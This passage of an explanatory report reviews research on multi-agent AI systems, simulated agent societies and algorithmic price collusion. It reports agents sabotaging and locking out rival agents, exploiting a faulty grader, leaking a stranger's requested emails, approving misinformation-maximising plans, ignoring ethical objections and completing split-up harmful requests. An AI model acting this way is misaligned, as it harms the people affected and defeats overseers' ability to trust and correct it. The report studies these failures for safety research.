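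Shen's group offers two explanations, both based on the agents' messages. One is that dividing a task also divides responsibility for it. Agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, did those jobs without considering the ethics of the whole plan, whereas the single agent had to consider the whole problem. The other is that objections had little effect. Some agents ignored emails that raised ethical concerns and then stopped writing to the senders. Others added caveats to a harmful plan instead of rejecting it. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation, and a second agent approved it despite having written a more balanced algorithm itself.

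Both explanations are plausible, but reading messages cannot show how much each contributed to the gap. Shen's group also reports that simple review steps did not close it.

The results for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent, show that the gap is not inevitable. In the consulting and sepsis treatment tasks, teams of the newer model behaved much better than teams of the older one, while single agents changed little. In the news task, single agents and teams improved by the same amount, so the gap remained. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini's teams often failed to format their emails correctly. All these models are now several versions old, so the results are better evidence of what can happen than of how current products behave.

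### How the team is organised

Shen and colleagues tested 90 versions of their consulting firm, with 3 to 16 agents and with flat, hierarchical, centralised or random lines of communication. These differences in structure had little effect on the scores compared with the share of agents that the researchers had told to ignore ethics, which mattered much more.

In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) found that structure mattered a great deal when a malicious user made harmful requests. They gave the same requests to a single GPT-4o agent and to teams in which a coordinator assigned the work.

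| Who did the work | Harmful browser tasks completed | Harmful coding tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10% | 9% |
| Coordinator and one worker, which reported back after every action | 3% | 25% |
| Coordinator and two specialists | 38% | 26% |
| Coordinator and three specialists | 27% | 24% |
| Coordinator and four specialists | 31% | 18% |

An agent that sees only a small part of a harmful request may not recognise it as harmful. Reporting back after every action gave the lowest rate of harm in browser tasks but one of the highest in coding tasks, so no structure was safest for both. Ordinary performance tests would not have revealed the danger, because the team with two specialists completed 95% of harmless browser tasks, compared with 93% for the single agent. Hagag and colleagues also tested newer models and found that the size and direction of these effects depended on the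 model.

The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, since both sets of results fit the idea that dividing a task does more damage than any particular chain of command. All of Shen's firms already divided the work between agents with different roles, and the researchers mainly varied who could write to whom. Hagag's group varied how finely the work was divided, and compared each version with an agent that did everything. But division can't be the whole explanation, because Hagag and colleagues found that communication lines and shared memory also affected safety.

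In a third experiment, reported in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), swarms of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. Some swarms had a chief executive, some had assigned roles, and others had to organise themselves. How a swarm was organised made little difference, and all the games were bad. The choice of model mattered more. Two older models produced a lot of conflicting code that never became part of the game, while two newer ones avoided conflict mostly by working on separate files.

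Most of the benefit of a team seems to come from the first few extra agents. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that Claude Opus 5.5 gained most when Anthropic increased a team from one agent to ten, and much less beyond that. It also cites an estimate by Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, of how much agents interfere with each other. In the usual form of the model he uses, *N* agents work as fast as *N*^λ agents that never interfere. Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, so 100 agents would do the work of about 10 to 25.

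Ethics may also decline with as few as two agents. In the software tasks, single Opus 4.1 agents scored about 0.95 for ethics, while teams of two, four and eight scored roughly between 0.75 and 0.85. A company therefore cannot assume that it avoids the problem by using only a few agents.

### Whether correction keeps up with error

The DeepMind objectors were right but could not stop the cheats. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar failures in 15 simulated scenarios, including group decisions, competition for cheap computing time and work passed along a chain of agents. The researchers repeated each scenario, changing one feature of the interaction at a time, such as who could talk to whom, while keeping the agents' roles and instructions the same.

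In the group decisions, a majority could gradually bring the group round to its position even when the moderator had initially opposed it. When the researchers presented one agent as an authority, other agents dropped plans that met the required standards and followed the authority instead. In the competition for computing time, agents could pay to move up the queue, and some repeatedly took the cheap slots, leaving others with slow service or unfinished jobs. Telling agents to behave fairly often did not prevent unfair behaviour when they benefited from it and no rule of the simulation stopped them.

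Unclear instructions also caused failures, and teams did worst when the instructions were moderately vague. Agents followed clear instructions and worked out their own division of labour when the instructions were very vague. When the instructions were only moderately vague, the agents' attempts to adapt clashed with the roles they already had.

Huang and colleagues report that such failures were frequent across repeated trials. Their method works well for showing which feature of a group causes a failure, but they mainly compare groups with other groups. They also built each scenario around a particular danger, so failures may be less frequent in ordinary work.

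Anthropic found that good information can fail to spread even when no agent does anything wrong. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but individual agents also held facts that together favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, but groups of the other Claude models did so in 17% to 36%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

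Agents might do better on this test if they trusted a lone dissenter more, but they would also be easier to fool. In another test, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four others, one of which sometimes lied. As it lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Anthropic argues that making agents uniformly more trusting or more sceptical would fix one problem and worsen the other. However, Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so a model can get better at judging when to trust.

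None of these experiments properly measures whether bad conduct spreads faster than correction. The DeepMind study comes closest, but its setup favored bad conduct. The system automatically copied every accepted fake into the library, whereas a warning worked only if other agents read it and chose to act on it. In Shen's and Huang's experiments, corrections failed because other agents ignored or outvoted them, rather than because they came too late. Faster warnings would not solve that problem unless someone also had to respond to them.

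### Two weeks in a live laboratory

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied six agents in a less controlled setting. They set up the agents with OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to tools, long-term memory and messaging services. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual computer and used email and the chat service Discord. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail.

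Most of the failures that Shapira and colleagues describe in detail needed only one agent and a persuasive person. One agent, for example, gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. The clearest failure that required two agents was a conversation that went on for at least nine days. A researcher had told the agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. During the conversation, they designed a protocol for coordinating their work, which nobody had requested. They used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, which is few compared with the 27 million used by one of Anthropic's bug-hunting swarms. The more serious problem was that the task had no end point and neither agent asked for one.

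In an earlier attempt to start a loop, one agent mistook its own messages for those of a twin and began posting its source code publicly to compare itself with the twin. The other agent identified the mistake but did nothing about it. The first agent resolved the confusion after about six minutes. Shapira and colleagues also report that agents passed unsafe practices and libellous claims to one another.

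The idea for the loop experiment came from a false alarm. The owner of two agents thought the agents were stuck in an endless conversation and shut one down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages. Even in a small laboratory, it was hard to tell at first whether the agents or a human had kept the conversation going.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to find out whether serious failures were possible, which a single example can establish. They did not try to estimate how often agents fail. The agents' software was also new and unreliable, and people started most of their actions. The study is therefore useful for finding dangers that more controlled experiments might miss, but it cannot show how common those dangers are or whether groups are worse than single agents.

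### Failures that need a second agent

Some failures cannot happen when an agent works alone. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model access to one program and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. With every model tested, agents soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage their work. Some locked the others out of the system.

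Of 120 runs with Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. But the truce rate understates the damage, because Mythos agents often locked out their rivals before making peace. The conflict also began with a human mistake, since the three instructions cannot all be carried out at once. A company whose departments control their own agents could easily make the same mistake.

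The experiments by Shen's and Hagag's groups are more informative about tasks that one agent could do alone, because both also tested a single agent. Some harmful behaviour was much rarer with a single agent but did not disappear. GPT-4o completed 10% of the harmful browser tasks alone.

The press accounts of the DeepMind study mention no such comparison. Researchers could make one by giving a single agent the same problems, the same faulty grader and as much computing power as the whole swarm. The single agent might find the flaw too, but a swarm has more chances. If each of 100 agents independently had a 1% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that at least one would find it is about 63%. Identical models may search in similar ways, which would lower that figure, but with a shared library only one agent has to find the flaw for the others to use it. A grader that works when a company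 tests it with one agent may therefore fail with a hundred.

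## Simulated societies of agents

The agents in the team experiments usually had a job to finish. Researchers simulate whole societies to find out what effects build up in larger groups over longer periods.

To simulate a society, researchers first write a profile for each agent, for example a 52-year-old nurse who votes Republican and likes fishing, and put it in a language model's instructions. The program that runs the simulation records what each agent has seen and done, and adds the latest part of this record to the agent's next prompt as its memory. The researchers also decide which agents can interact, by linking them in a network or pairing them at random. In each round, agents see what some of the others have done and respond by posting, replying, following someone or trading. The program then measures the state of the whole group, such as how many agents agree or how many followers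 the most popular one has.

Some of these simulations are used to study AI agents, so their agents only need to resemble the ones companies use. Others use agents as stand-ins for people, and those agents have to behave like people.

### A convention without a leader

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied AI agents for their own sake, without giving them profiles. The agents played the *naming game*, in which two agents picked at random each choose a letter from the same list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they do not. Each agent remembers only its last five meetings. It does not know it belongs to a group of 24, so it has no reason to seek agreement beyond its current partner.

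Matches were rare at first, but every population eventually settled on a single letter. This happened with all four models tested (three versions of Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and in groups of 200 agents. No agent led the others. An agent that had just matched usually kept its letter, so a letter that was slightly more common produced more matches and gained more users.

The populations also favoured particular letters, even when the agents had shown no preference at the start. In a version with only Q and M, Llama 3 agents with no memory chose M in 2,435 of 5,000 trials, just under half. Yet all 40 Llama 3 populations settled on M, as did all 40 Llama 3.1 populations and 36 of the 40 Llama 2 populations. The evidence for Claude is weaker, because 26 of its 40 populations chose M, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in twelve.

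Flint Ashery and colleagues traced Llama 3.1's bias toward the letter M to the agents' third meeting. An agent that had failed to match in its first two meetings, playing Q against M and then M against Q, chose M 55% of the time. Without this bias, an agent with the opposite history would have chosen Q 55% of the time, but it did so only 15% of the time. Across all histories, agents chose M in 56% of third meetings. Later partners were then more likely to encounter M, match on it and keep it.

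The individual agents were therefore biased, but only in how they reacted to certain histories. A tester could have found this by giving a single agent one of those histories. With two letters and a memory of five meetings, there are 1,024 full histories to try, but with ten letters there are 10 billion. The tester would also need to know which histories come up often. Llama 3.1 agents leaned very slightly towards Q in their second meeting, so a forecast based on that meeting would have been wrong.

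### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues then started with populations that already agreed on a letter and added committed agents, which always played the other letter. With enough committed agents, the whole population switched.

| Model | Agents in the population | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
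| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

An earlier experiment with people found that a committed minority of about 25% could overturn a convention. Among the agents, the threshold varied with the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents, while Llama 2 populations abandoned M only when two-thirds of the agents were committed to replacing it. The tests were small, with ten runs per condition for most models and three for Llama 3, whose agents also had a shorter memory.

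This is some of the most direct experimental evidence on how a few agents can gain influence over many. Someone who controlled a handful of agents could change what all the others do by having those agents refuse to change. But an agent in the experiment loses nothing by changing letters once its partners have changed. A habit that benefits the agents or their owners would probably be harder to overturn.

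Agents' wording may shift more easily than their opinions. Berjawi et al. (2026), in *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, placed persistently biased agents among neutral ones. The neutral agents' language often moved close to the biased minority's, even when their stated numerical opinions had moved only moderately. Someone judging the group by its posts could therefore overestimate how much the minority had persuaded it.

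Newer results on the naming game are mixed. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models, and six reached a convention by the earliest point at which the test could detect one. In the five of these with full records, the agents matched in all of the first twenty meetings, always on the first name in the list. Agents that all pick the first name don't need to interact to agree, so this is a shared habit rather than an emergent convention. Flint Ashery's group had avoided this problem by shuffling the list for each agent at every meeting.

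The benchmark confirmed that committed minorities can overturn a convention and that the threshold varies by model. None of the seven thresholds that could be estimated fell within the human range of 21% to 25%. Two models switched at 20%, but that small gap means little in a group of 24, where each agent is about 4% of the population. The other five needed a minority of 30% or more. In two further models, no minority that the researchers tried was large enough.

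### Echo chambers and unequal attention

*Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini agents to simulate 500 social media users. Each had a profile based on a survey of American voters, including age, income, religion and party. At each of 10,000 steps, one randomly chosen user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow another user. Each timeline contained five posts from accounts the user followed and five popular posts from accounts the user didn't follow.

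The users divided along party lines, with about 92% of links connecting users of the same party. The average score was −0.84 on an index that runs from −1 (all links within a party) to 1 (all links between parties). Attention was also very unequal. The top 10% of users had 75% to 80% of all followers, and 10% of posts received 90% of reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in follower numbers.

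Larooij and Törnberg then tested six remedies, in stronger forms than a real platform would be likely to accept.

| Change to the platform | Followers of the most popular user | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | |
| Show strangers' posts in order of time | 56 | Partisan users gained more of an advantage |
| Favour posts with few reposts | 132 | Party divisions unchanged |
| Favour posts from the other party | 188 | Little change |
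| Favour empathetic and well-reasoned posts | 168 | Partisan users lost some of their advantage, but attention was slightly less equal overall |
| Hide follower and repost counts | 190 | Users followed and reposted more |
| Hide users' profiles | 192 | Little change |

No remedy solved all three problems. Favouring empathetic and well-reasoned posts did the most to reduce party divisions, but about 87% of links were still within a party.

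Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without a recommendation algorithm. Their results support this for the party divisions but not for most of the inequality. The standard version of their platform filled half of each timeline with popular posts from strangers, which is a simple recommendation algorithm. When they replaced this timeline with a chronological feed, the party divisions remained, but the Gini coefficient for followers fell from 0.83 to 0.51, on a scale where 0 means every user has the same number of followers and 1 means one user has them all.

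The divisions are relevant to social fragmentation, and the unequal attention to concentrated influence. But the experiment measured whom users followed, not whether they lost trust in each other or came to believe different facts. The match with real platforms is also weak evidence that the simulated users behave like people because, as Larooij and Törnberg note, very unequal distributions of this kind appear in many different systems.

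### Whether agents drift apart or together

In *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied how agents' opinions change. They gave each of 1,000 GPT-3.5 agents an opinion on a five-point scale from left to right, but no age, job or other background. In each round, an agent wrote reasons for its opinion, chose another agent to talk to and tried to persuade it. Agents then updated their opinions based on the messages they received, and could end contact with anyone.

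The share of neutral agents fell from 40% at the start to 22.5% on the political parties, 5.1% on an abortion ban and 0.4% on gun control by the end. The rest had split into a left-leaning and a right-leaning camp, and agents mostly talked to others in their own camp. This division depended on agents choosing whom they talked to. When Piao and colleagues made them talk to random partners or fixed contacts instead, one camp came to dominate.

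The left-leaning camp was larger at first, partly because GPT-3.5 leaned left. One agent that was supposed to be neutral declared strong support for the Democratic party. Piao's group then told the agents to check that what they wrote matched their current opinions. This made the camps about equal in size, but the population still divided. The researchers therefore argue that the polarisation comes from interaction rather than from the model's bias. But an agent that keeps checking its words against its opinion may be harder to persuade, so the instruction could have helped to keep the camps apart.

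A few influential agents had a large effect on polarisation. Influencers who sent radical messages to everyone increased it, while neutral ones reduced it by 28.2%. Adding neutral influencers after the camps had formed reduced it by only 8.8%, and telling agents to be open-minded reduced it by 11.8%. Piao and colleagues define polarisation as the average distance from a neutral opinion, so these percentages don't directly measure how divided the agents were. A population in which everyone held the same extreme view would get the highest possible score.

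In other experiments, agents tended to agree. *Agent-based Modeling* (2026) contrasts Piao's result with Chuang and colleagues' (2024), whose agents drifted towards consensus unless the researchers gave them a bias towards information that confirmed their views. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) tested five models and found much the same. Its strongly opinionated agents either moved towards a hostile neighbour or stayed where they were, whereas Piao's group had found that contact with opponents could make agents more extreme. When the researchers started with two opposed communities, the gap between them shrank to between 38% and 55% of its original size. It hardly changed when they told the agents to favour information that confirmed their views.

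In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026), the same rules led to consensus with some models and to lasting or growing division with others. Division also required agents with a committed persona or group identity, so the result shows that agents can maintain or deepen a division, but not that they create one. The experiment covered only two questions of economic policy, whereas Piao's agents discussed guns and abortion. Neither this experiment nor the one with opposed communities exactly repeats Piao's, but together they cast doubt on whether agents generally polarise unless told to hold firm views.

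Agents with no fixed opinions therefore seem more likely to become alike than to split into separate groups. But campaigns and partisan users will often give firm opinions to the agents that speak for them, and populations of such agents could stay divided for a long time.

### Passing a story along a chain

Shared facts can also disappear without any disagreement, as happened when Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite news articles, for example for teenagers or in a humorous tone. After eight rewrites, the model could answer fewer than 60% of the factual questions that GPT-4 had written about the originals. Each rewrite lost roughly 6% of the remaining answers.

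Suppose two people each read a version from a different chain of rewrites, and each version preserves 60% of the facts. If the losses are independent, the readers share 36% of the original facts. In practice they would probably share more, because rewriters are likely to drop the same minor details.

The test does not separate facts that GPT-3.5 changed from those it left out, although omitting a date from a humorous summary does not make the summary false. Hammond and colleagues also cite Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), who ran a similar experiment and found that repeated retelling can reinforce gender stereotypes.

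In both experiments, the text passed along a single chain, so an error could not multiply as it can in a branching network above the spread threshold. But agents could not recover a lost fact, because each rewrite started from the previous version. An agent that could look up the original article would avoid much of the loss.

### How well the simulations match people

Language models learn from human text, which includes many descriptions of partisan arguments and echo chambers. A model that plays a Republican on social media may follow other Republicans because that is what usually happens in such text. If so, the simulation repeats a known pattern and may not predict how people would respond to a new kind of platform. This matters less for predicting what AI agents themselves will do, since deployed agents learned from the same kind of text. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors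 and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy analysed 7 million posts and interactions among 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai, a language-model social network older than the better-known Moltbook. Those agents also tended to connect with similar agents and to influence each other.

The agents differ clearly from people in some ways. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) cites evidence that they reproduce toxic behaviour poorly and write less varied posts than people do. According to *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026), agents also generally avoid intense conflict, so simulations of conflict may understate how hostile people become. Berjawi and colleagues cite research in which simulations were more accurate for Western, English-speaking groups than for others.

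Few researchers have compared a simulated society with a real one. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) describes a "validation crisis", in which many studies rely on people to judge whether the output looks plausible. Park and colleagues tested individual agents more strictly, by building them from interviews with 1,052 people and comparing the agents' survey answers with the people's own. This does not test what happens when the agents interact. For a whole community, *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) proposes comparing a simulated technology forum with 30 separate month-long samples from the real one, including who replies to whom and how toxic the posts are.

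In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy meant to increase engagement with reliable news, and compared its effect on agents with the results of a field study of people. The 13,835 agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, read feeds of 40 real Twitter posts.

| Change to the feed | News as a share of agents' likes, comments, reposts and follows |
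|---|---|
| None | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added | 7.6% |
| Four news posts added | 12.0% |
| Two news posts added, under a celebrity's name | 15.0% |
| Two news posts added, near the top of the feed | 40.8% |

In the field study, adding news had also increased people's attention to news, by a similar amount relative to how much was added. But the field study measured how much news people watched, whereas the simulation counted actions such as likes. The comparison also did not cover the most effective change in the simulation, moving news to the top. Each agent received its whole feed in one prompt, and some models in the naming game always chose the first item on a list. The agents may therefore have responded to the order of the text in a way that people scrolling through a feed would not. Li, Wertz and colleagues recommend using such simulations to choose which remedies to test on people,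 not to replace those tests.

The choice of model can change the result in simulations of trade as well as opinion. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which agents could share resources and later generations inherited successful strategies. Claude agents cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and then declined, while Gemini agents often cooperated less than 60% of the time. Larooij and Törnberg, however, got similar patterns when they replaced GPT-4o-mini with Llama and DeepSeek models.

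Prompt wording may matter less for some results. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) cites a study in which rewording the prompts changed how readily individual agents switched but left the group's overall behaviour similar. In the opinion experiments, by contrast, a prompt telling agents to favour information that confirmed their views was enough to prevent two communities from moving closer together.

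Recent publication dates can also be misleading, because new studies may rely on older models. Li and Wertz's group used GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) extends the naming game to structured networks, but it reuses the recorded behaviour of four earlier models instead of running new ones. Reusing recorded behaviour makes very large simulations feasible, but it cannot show how current agents would behave.

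None of these simulated populations included people. Piao and colleagues recommend mixing people and agents in future experiments, because a division among agents harms society only if it affects what people believe or how they treat each other.

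## Price and trading records from markets that use algorithms

Petrol stations, landlords and share traders already use programs to set prices or place orders. Their records can show whether anything like the collusion between simulated sellers happens in real markets. Most of these programs are far simpler than today's AI agents and do little more than choose a price or the size of an order. Companies rarely say which programs they use, so economists often have to infer this from the prices.

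### Petrol stations in Germany

Since August 2013, petrol stations in Germany have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time. The authorities were worried about high prices and tacit collusion, and wanted to help drivers find cheap fuel. But pricing programs can use the same data to track every price change rival stations make.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied how petrol stations' profits changed after advanced pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017. They had no list of the stations that used it, so they looked for stations that suddenly began to price differently. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four economists, describe the method in a summary of the accepted paper. The team tracked how often each station changed its price, how quickly it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it reacted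 to changes in the oil price and the local weather. For each of the four measures, they found the week when the station's behaviour changed most clearly. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes came within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

Stations that adopt new software may also have better managers or busier locations, which would raise their profits anyway. The economists therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted the software. A head office that helps pay for the software makes adoption more likely at all its stations, regardless of local conditions. This method would give a wrong answer if the same head offices had changed their pricing policy in some other way at the same time.

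The main measure was the *margin*, the pump price minus taxes and the wholesale cost of the fuel. The estimates grew as the team revised the study, from Assad's 2020 version to a draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) and then the accepted paper.

| Version | Average rise in margins after adoption | Rise where every station in a small market adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 working paper | 9%, only at stations with competitors | 28% (two stations) |
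| 2021 draft | 9% | 38% (two stations) |
| Accepted paper, as summarised in 2023 | About 15% | Almost 40% (two or three stations) |

The 28% figure is therefore out of date. The pattern was the same in every version, and average margins did not clearly rise at stations without a local competitor or in two-station markets where only one station adopted.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. In the 2021 draft, margins in two-station markets rose by 3.2 cents a litre from a base of 8.4 cents, but the range of error runs from about 0.8 to 5.6 cents, or 10% to 66% of the base. The estimate also depends on a small group of markets, because only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station markets had two adopters. Pump prices in these markets rose by an estimated 4 cents a litre, which adds €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

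### Learned collusion and other explanations

Assad and colleagues concluded that the software had raised margins by weakening competition. A program that only predicts demand or tracks wholesale costs could also raise profits without harming competition, but it should help stations with no rivals too. In the 2021 draft, average margins at those stations barely changed, and their highest prices fell by 1.2 cents.

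They also found signs that the programs had learned to avoid price wars. In markets with two adopters, margins were an estimated 0.6 cents higher in the first six months, 1.2 cents higher in the next six and 3.9 cents higher after a year. Only the last figure was statistically significant. This gradual rise resembles the long training that Calvano's simulated sellers needed. With two adopters, a station also became about 18 percentage points more likely to cut its price within five minutes of a rival's cut, but it was no quicker to follow price rises. In markets without the software, the usually more expensive station undercut its rival on about one day in ten. With two adopters, this seemed to stop. Assad and colleagues infer that each program learned not to undercut the other, because the rival would match the cut almost at once and no customers would be won.

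Part of this evidence is circular, because the 2021 draft used quick reactions to rivals as one of its three signs of adoption, so the stations it identified were partly chosen for reacting quickly. That selection would not explain why they matched only price cuts, and the rise in margins remained when the economists left out this sign.

High prices could also come from programs that never learn to compete properly. Assad and colleagues argue that margins would then start high and perhaps fall as the programs improved, which is the opposite of what they found. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that simulated sellers can appear to punish price cuts without posing an effective threat. Nobody can repeat that test on the German stations without access to their pricing software.

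Speed alone might explain higher prices. Brown and MacKay (2023) show in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* that fast programs can raise prices without the usual collusive strategies. If a company commits itself to software that matches any cut within minutes, its rival gains almost nothing by cutting. Their model predicts that prices rise even when only one seller has the faster technology. Assad and colleagues tested this, found no such rise, and concluded that the model does not fit German petrol. The model also predicts that prices can reach collusive levels when all sellers use fast programs, which their test does not rule out. The year's delay is the best reason to prefer learning as an explanation, since faster reactions should have had an effect sooner.

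*Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) uses data on which software each Swedish station used and when. Only a handful of stations used AI between 2021 and 2023, and their margins were somewhat lower on average, although they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. This does not contradict the German result, which appeared only where all the local rivals had adopted pricing software. Programs with fixed rules were much more common in Sweden, and three of the four major chains bought theirs from outside suppliers. In markets with two stations, programs appeared to react to price cuts faster than people did. Fast matching of price cuts is weak evidence of learning, because a fixed rule can do it too.

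Evidence from online shops is consistent with the German study. Lee cites Musolff (2022), who found patterns on Amazon that fit tacit collusion, and Chen and colleagues (2016), who found that automatic repricing was widespread there. Repricing programs can also raise each other's prices by accident, as the two booksellers' programs did.

### Software that sets rents for competing landlords

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that gives landlords daily rent recommendations. In *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), White House economists estimated that landlords used its programs for nearly one in four rented homes in American apartment buildings.

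The US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in 2024. According to the Justice Department, the company's software used private information that competing landlords had shared and had features designed to limit rent cuts. RealPage also hosted meetings where competing property managers exchanged sensitive information. The two sides announced a settlement in November 2025, under which RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025).

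In a settlement with the US Justice Department, RealPage agreed to stop using rivals' private data to recommend rents and to stop training its models on data from active leases, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). It will also stop surveying landlords for such information, ProPublica reports. A judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in 2026, according to WSOC-TV. The federal case against RealPage therefore ended without a ruling on whether its software had helped landlords fix rents. Two large landlords, Greystar and LivCor, also settled with the government.

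Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, collected data on American apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019, including which management companies used pricing software. Landlords who used it cut rents more in downturns and raised them more in recoveries than other landlords did. Better forecasting should produce this pattern, which can benefit tenants when demand is weak.

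To look for coordination, Calder-Wang and Kim modelled how tenants choose between apartments, then compared the case where each landlord maximises their own profit with the case where users of the same software maximise their joint profit. Suppose a building raises its rent and loses ten tenants, four of whom move to a rival building that uses the same software. The two buildings together have lost only six tenants, so a program that maximises their combined profit will choose a higher rent than a landlord who considers only their own. The data fitted joint maximisation, which added an average of $25 a month to the rent of each of 4.2 million homes, or about $1.3 billion a year in total.

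The amount is uncertain. The White House economists, who also tried to isolate the effect of coordination, estimated it at $70 a month and more than $3.8 billion in 2023, according to the National Low Income Housing Coalition's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. The newer study's data also end in 2019, only two years after RealPage bought its main competitor's software.

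An article at PYMNTS, based on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, gives a reason to expect a small effect. Apartment buildings are usually almost full, so a tenant who leaves one building because of the rent often cannot move into the one next door. The second landlord therefore gains little from the first one's higher rent, and landlords have less to gain by coordinating. According to the article, a landlord who leaves an apartment empty for a while may also simply be waiting for a better offer.

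A test that compares two descriptions of a market can also show only which one fits better, and both could be wrong. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary draft from January 2026, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues note that sharing information can change prices even when every landlord acts alone. They are building a model to separate this effect from collusion.

### A shared adviser or separate programs

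The rent study and the laboratory experiments concern different kinds of collusion. RealPage advised many competing landlords and could see their private data. Lawyers call this a *hub-and-spoke* arrangement, with the software company as the hub and the landlords as the spokes. A human consultant with the same data could recommend high rents to everyone, so the arrangement does not require a program that learns about its rivals, or even AI. In 2026, the Justice Department also settled a case with Agri Stats, which collects and shares data on the meat industry.

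Simulated sellers such as Calvano's share no adviser and reach high prices only by reacting to each other. The rent study found coordination between users of the same software, so it is not evidence of whether sellers without a common adviser do this in real markets.

The German stations could belong to either group. If two neighbouring stations bought their software from the same supplier, that supplier might have acted as a hub, and Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of petrol-pricing software to find out. Rival companies whose agents run on the same language model would fall in between, because their agents may behave in similar ways, such as opening with a high price, without access to each other's private data.

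### What competition law covers

Competition law in most countries prohibits agreements between rivals, but not high prices themselves. Two petrol stations that agree to keep their prices up break the law, even if they use software to carry out the agreement. Clark and Ershov explain that there is normally no violation if each station buys its own program and the programs arrive at high prices without any contact between the owners. Courts look for evidence of communication because high prices can have innocent causes, such as rising costs, and because nobody can inspect the pricing rule in a manager's head.

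A program's rules, by contrast, are written in its code. Some economists therefore want to prohibit certain pricing rules, or have regulators test programs in simulated markets before companies use them. A regulator could reject a program that punishes every price cut. But this test would miss sellers that keep prices high without effective threats. A rule spread across the inner workings of a language model is also much harder to inspect than a table of scores. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested in 2018 that if collusion by algorithm became more common, companies accused of it might have to prove that their software had not contributed. It also suggested rules making software suppliers liable.

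The law deals more effectively with pricing algorithms that competitors share than with separate ones. In the United States, the legal risk depends on what information competitors share and how they use it, according to lawyers in Reuters' *Recent DOJ settlements, statements provide guidance to manage information sharing antitrust risk* (2026). The government also considers whether sellers can see information that buyers cannot, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Revisiting Information Sharing in the Wake of Agri Stats and RealPage* (2026). The Justice Department's settlements bind only the companies that signed them. A more general California law, in force since January 2026, prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade and pressuring a business to adopt the algorithm's price. It would still not cover separate programs that learn on their own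 to keep prices high.

Governments can also regulate how sellers change their prices, without having to prove collusion. Since 1 April 2026, German petrol stations may raise their prices only once a day, at noon, but can cut them at any time. They previously changed prices more than 20 times a day. The government wanted to make prices easier for drivers to follow and to reduce the number of sudden increases.

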